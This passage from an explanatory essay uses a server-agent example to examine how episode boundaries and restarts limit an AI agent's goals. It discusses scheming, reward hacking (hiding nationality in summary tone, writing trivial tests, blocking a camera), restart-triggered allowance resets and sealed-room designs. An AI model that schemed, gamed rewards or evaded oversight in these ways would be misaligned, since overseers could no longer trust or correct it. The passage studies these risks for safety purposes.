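4. The episode still in progress makes less and less difference as n grows.

Under Rule C, an agent that is expected to spend 25 steps of each 1,000-step episode over the cap will be over it on 2.5% of steps in the long run. The expected total is an average over many possible episodes, but the theorem shows that the long-run rate holds in the one deployment the company has. The theorem doesn't limit how bad a single session can be.

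When episodes vary in length, the formula divides the average number of bad steps per episode by the average episode length. This is different from averaging each episode's share of bad steps. Suppose half of the episodes last 100 steps, with 10 over the cap, and the other half last 1,900 steps, with 19 over the cap. The average share is 5.5%, but the long-run rate is 14.5/1,000, or 1.45%. A fixed allowance per episode can also become too loose. If crashes end episodes after 200 steps on average, an allowance of 25 bad steps permits a rate of 12.5%. An agent that can trigger a restart can also give itself a new allowance.

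*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) proves a related result about the states an agent visits, treating repeated episodes as one endless process. It assumes that what happens at the start of an episode has the same probabilities every time, whatever the agent did before, and that the average episode length is finite under every policy. Each policy then has exactly one *steady state*, a distribution over states that stays the same from one step to the next. The average reward per step in that distribution equals the expected reward per episode divided by the expected episode length, as in the renewal-reward theorem.

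However, the process may never settle into its steady state. If all episodes last exactly 1,000 steps, step 1,001 is always a fresh start, so the distribution of states keeps cycling. In Huang's simulations, this distribution settled after about two average episode lengths for a one-legged robot and about 24 for a humanoid, but it kept fluctuating for a cheetah. Adding a pause of random length before each episode made it settle within about three average episode lengths for both the humanoid and the cheetah.

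The theorems on learning without resets had to assume that the agent can return to earlier states. With true resets, the agent returns regardless of its policy. Huang concludes that a continuing task that meets the usual ergodicity assumption is arguably episodic, because its recurring states can serve as boundaries between episodes.

The renewal-reward theorem also applies to such natural boundaries. If the server agent regularly returns to a state with exactly 1,000 GB free, no open alerts and nothing relevant in its memory, each return starts a new episode in the mathematical sense. But an agent that never deletes its logs won't return to that state.

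### What a restart leaves in place

Ending a session clears the agent's context, but many other things carry its effects into the next session.

| What carries the past forward | After a restart of the agent | What a full reset would require |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's context | empty apart from its instructions | nothing more |
| Notes in files | still there | deleting them |
| Disk contents and settings | unchanged | restoring an earlier copy, which loses the day's work |
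| Open alerts | still open, perhaps unknown to the new session | answering all of them first |
| Messages already sent | still in other people's inboxes | impossible |
| Other people's plans | still based on what the agent did | impossible |

A restart therefore helps with failures caused by the context. For example, if compaction has removed a rule from the agent's history, the next session begins with the rule in place. The other rows break the assumption that every episode starts the same way. Monday's session may begin with an empty disk and Tuesday's with a nearly full one, so their costs are neither independent nor identically distributed.

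Even if they were, small risks per session would still add up over a long deployment.

#### Rule A: the disk must never be full

At one step a minute, a day has 1,440 steps. The earlier agent that never deletes its logs would end its first day with 60 GB free and fill the disk an hour into the second, just as it would without the restart.

A restart can even cause a violation. Suppose a midnight restart interrupts a clean-up that has 20 steps left, with 20 GB free. The agent would have finished in time, but a new clean-up takes 50 steps, so the disk will fill up whatever the next session does.

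The company can restore the guarantee by adding a condition on how sessions end. Let S be the states with at least 50 GB free and no clean-up under way. If every session that starts in S keeps Rule A and also ends in S, the next session starts in S too, and the rule holds for as long as the sessions continue. Sessions don't need identical starting states, but the agent has to do both from *every* state in S, and tests that always start with an empty disk don't show that it can.

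The argument also works with small risks. If the probability that a session starting anywhere in S breaks the rule or ends outside S is at most p, the risk over n sessions is at most n × p. With p at one in a million, that is less than 0.4% over ten years of daily sessions.

#### Rule B: every alert must eventually get an answer

If the agent answers every alert before the end of the session in which it arrives, the whole deployment satisfies Rule B, regardless of the starting states. But this requirement makes midnight a deadline, and an agent can't reasonably answer an alert that arrives one minute before midnight.

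The company might therefore let a session pass if the agent hands its open alerts to the next session. But then the agent could hand over the same alert every night, and every session would pass while the alert stayed open forever. To prevent this, the hand-over has to include each alert's age, so that a deadline can apply across sessions.

#### Rule C: at most 25 of 1,000 steps over the cap

Rule C's rate allows 36 steps over the cap in a 1,440-step day. If the actual count never exceeds 36 in any session, the long-run rate can't exceed 2.5%, even if the sessions influence each other. A limit on the *expected* count may not ensure this, because the agent may meet the limit from the starting states in the tests but exceed it from the states its earlier sessions leave behind.

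A nightly count doesn't enforce the rolling-window version of the rule, because violations can still cluster just before and after midnight. If the cap is meant to limit lifetime wear on a power supply, a new allowance every night has no physical basis, because the restart doesn't repair the supply.

### Which span does training reward?

So far, the restart has divided up the deployment. Episodes in training have a different effect: they help determine which consequences influence what the agent learns. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, warns that the word "episode" has two meanings here:

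- The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit that developers have decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.
- The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences of its actions.

The second kind, the incentivized episode, is harder to identify. If training runs from January to July, this episode can't be longer than six months, because consequences after July can't affect the training. It may be much shorter, but labeling each day an episode doesn't limit the incentivized episode to one day.

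Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that makes one choice per day. It can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If training pushes it towards giving, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Simple policy-gradient algorithms, which make rewarded actions more likely, learn to take the reward of 1.

The server agent has a similar choice when it decides whether to leave a clean disk for tomorrow's session. The company wants it to care about tomorrow in this case, but may not want it to influence tomorrow in other ways, such as by teaching its users to send fewer alerts.

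### Short-sighted learners that influenced later data

The experiments behind this example date from 2020. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners that were supposed to be short-sighted would give up reward now to improve their later situation. In their game, the agent either cooperates with its future self or defects:

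| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 1/2 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. The learners used a discount factor of 0, so only the current reward should have counted and they should have defected. Those that used a simple policy-gradient algorithm almost always defected.

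The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent was still short-sighted, but selection favoured those whose earlier cooperation had put them in a better position.

Q-learning could produce cooperation without any selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the rewards that followed it. Because the agent tended to repeat its last action, cooperation mostly came after cooperation (reward 0) and defection after defection (reward −1/2). Q-learning therefore rated cooperation at least as highly as defection, although cooperation earned less whichever action the agent had taken before.

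They also simulated a news service in which recommendations change both what users like and which users stay. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The effect appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so weaker systems might pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited a different learner. This largely worked in the simple game but failed in the news simulation.

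The learners were tiny, the settings were artificial, and the simulation was built so that recommendations would affect users. The results still show that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. If the company trained 20 server agents on daily rewards and kept the ones with the best monthly record, it would be selecting for performance over a month.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

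Even if training rewards only what happens within a day, the agent may end up with longer-term goals. Carlsmith compares an agent that wants as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes with one that wants as many as possible over all time. Both may collect the same number in a ten-minute test. The second agent is a safety concern because it could behave well in training to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls *scheming*.

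There are several reasons to expect a model to have long-term goals. A goal such as "solve this problem" has no time limit unless something in training adds one. The model may also measure time in steps or words, so a habit of finishing within 100 clicks might not correspond to any fixed period in the real world. And a model with a mixture of short-term impulses might turn them into a long-term goal when it reflects on them.

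However, training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward within the episode. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem gets no credit if it spends them writing an appeal for future mathematicians to solve it. Developers can look for such goals by offering the model fewer coins during the episode in exchange for more afterwards, and can train it not to accept. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with long-term goals might refuse the trade to avoid being changed.

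Training could also create a long-term goal *because* the goal leads the model to perform well for strategic reasons. Carlsmith is unsure about this route, since training makes small changes and each one would have to improve the reward. Extending a goal from one day to two may not improve it.

These arguments are theoretical, and Carlsmith calls for experiments to test them. They are still reason enough not to assume that restarting an agent every night gives it goals that don't extend past the restart.

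### An agent in a sealed room

One way to make episodes limit an agent's aims is to physically isolate the agent from the outside world during each episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe a theoretical agent of this kind, called BoMAI, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining rewards are 0.

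The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards for that episode are final. Gaining power outside would therefore not increase the reward it is maximising.

The agent has to learn this, and it could instead come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains. It might then try to persuade the operator to start a process outside the room that later alters the memory. If nobody had ever altered the memory before, no experience inside the room would contradict this belief.

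Cohen and colleagues deal with the problem by giving less weight to models of the world that need more memory to predict what happens within an episode. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. They prove that, if the penalty is severe enough, the agent will almost certainly settle on harmless models after some number of episodes. It will also eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions.

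The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the agent's set of possible models includes the true one, that harmful models that predict accurately need more memory than harmless ones, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The result concerns only the long run. For the period before the agent settles on harmless models, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it will learn early that rewards stop when the door opens. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), has the same gap. Nobody could run the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

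The sealed room also doesn't reset the world. The operator may act on the agent's advice after leaving, and the room in the next episode may depend on what happened outside. The design removes the agent's reason to influence those events, but the advice may still be wrong or misleading. The design is unsuitable for the server agent, whose job is to change things outside the room during its episode.

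### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A more practical approach keeps the agent in contact with the world but changes what it learns from. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose each action a in state s for the highest value of

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a).

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what actually happens later.

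For the server agent, this could resolve the conflict between wanting a clean disk tomorrow and not wanting hidden influence on tomorrow. The overseer can approve a clean-up today because its benefit is easy to understand. The agent gets no extra reward if a plan helps tomorrow in a way the overseer did not foresee.

MONA is aimed at *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

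- **Writing tests and code.** A language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high and its code was poor. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Judging loan applications.** The model summarised each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The data were constructed so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.
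- **Pushing boxes.** In a small grid, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ended the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and got rewards for both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In the two language-model settings, both methods received the same rewards at each step. They differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier action. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast in the box-pushing task with the published code.

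The evidence is limited to simple cases. The language-model episodes had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance. The method also does not help with undesired actions that are rewarded immediately, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers.

The source of the approval matters a great deal. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality again, because the summary's tone affected the copy's decisions. An overseer who checked tomorrow's disk before approving today's session would likewise restore part of the incentive that MONA removes.

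Carlsmith also warns that, with any method of this kind, the model may come to pursue a long-term aim itself if overseers are good at rewarding actions that serve that aim. Short training episodes could then produce an agent with long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that the agent will never carry one out.

### What short mandates cost

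Much useful work takes longer than a session. The server agent may have to trace a fault that appears once a week, or wait two days for a spare part. At the start of each session, the agent has to find out what it was doing in the last one. If that takes 60 steps, it uses about 4% of a 1,440-step day, but 60% of a 100-step session.

Short-sighted training can also reduce performance. In the box-pushing task, a longer planning horizon generally improved performance, especially when the approval was inaccurate, but it also made the camera trick more likely. With moderately inaccurate approval, some intermediate horizons still gave good results without the trick. A designer would have to find such a horizon without knowing in advance what the trick would be.

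An agent trained with MONA is also unlikely to learn a good plan that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a 2016 game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, which they considered weak enough for developers to detect and correct most reward hacking. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

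Notes can restore some of the lost continuity, but they also let the agent in one session influence the next. A free-form diary could pass on a mistaken plan along with the facts. The company could instead have a separate program record only what the rules require: free disk space, any clean-up under way, the age of each open alert and the recent steps over the power cap. That would be enough to check the three rules across midnight, but probably not to trace the weekly fault.
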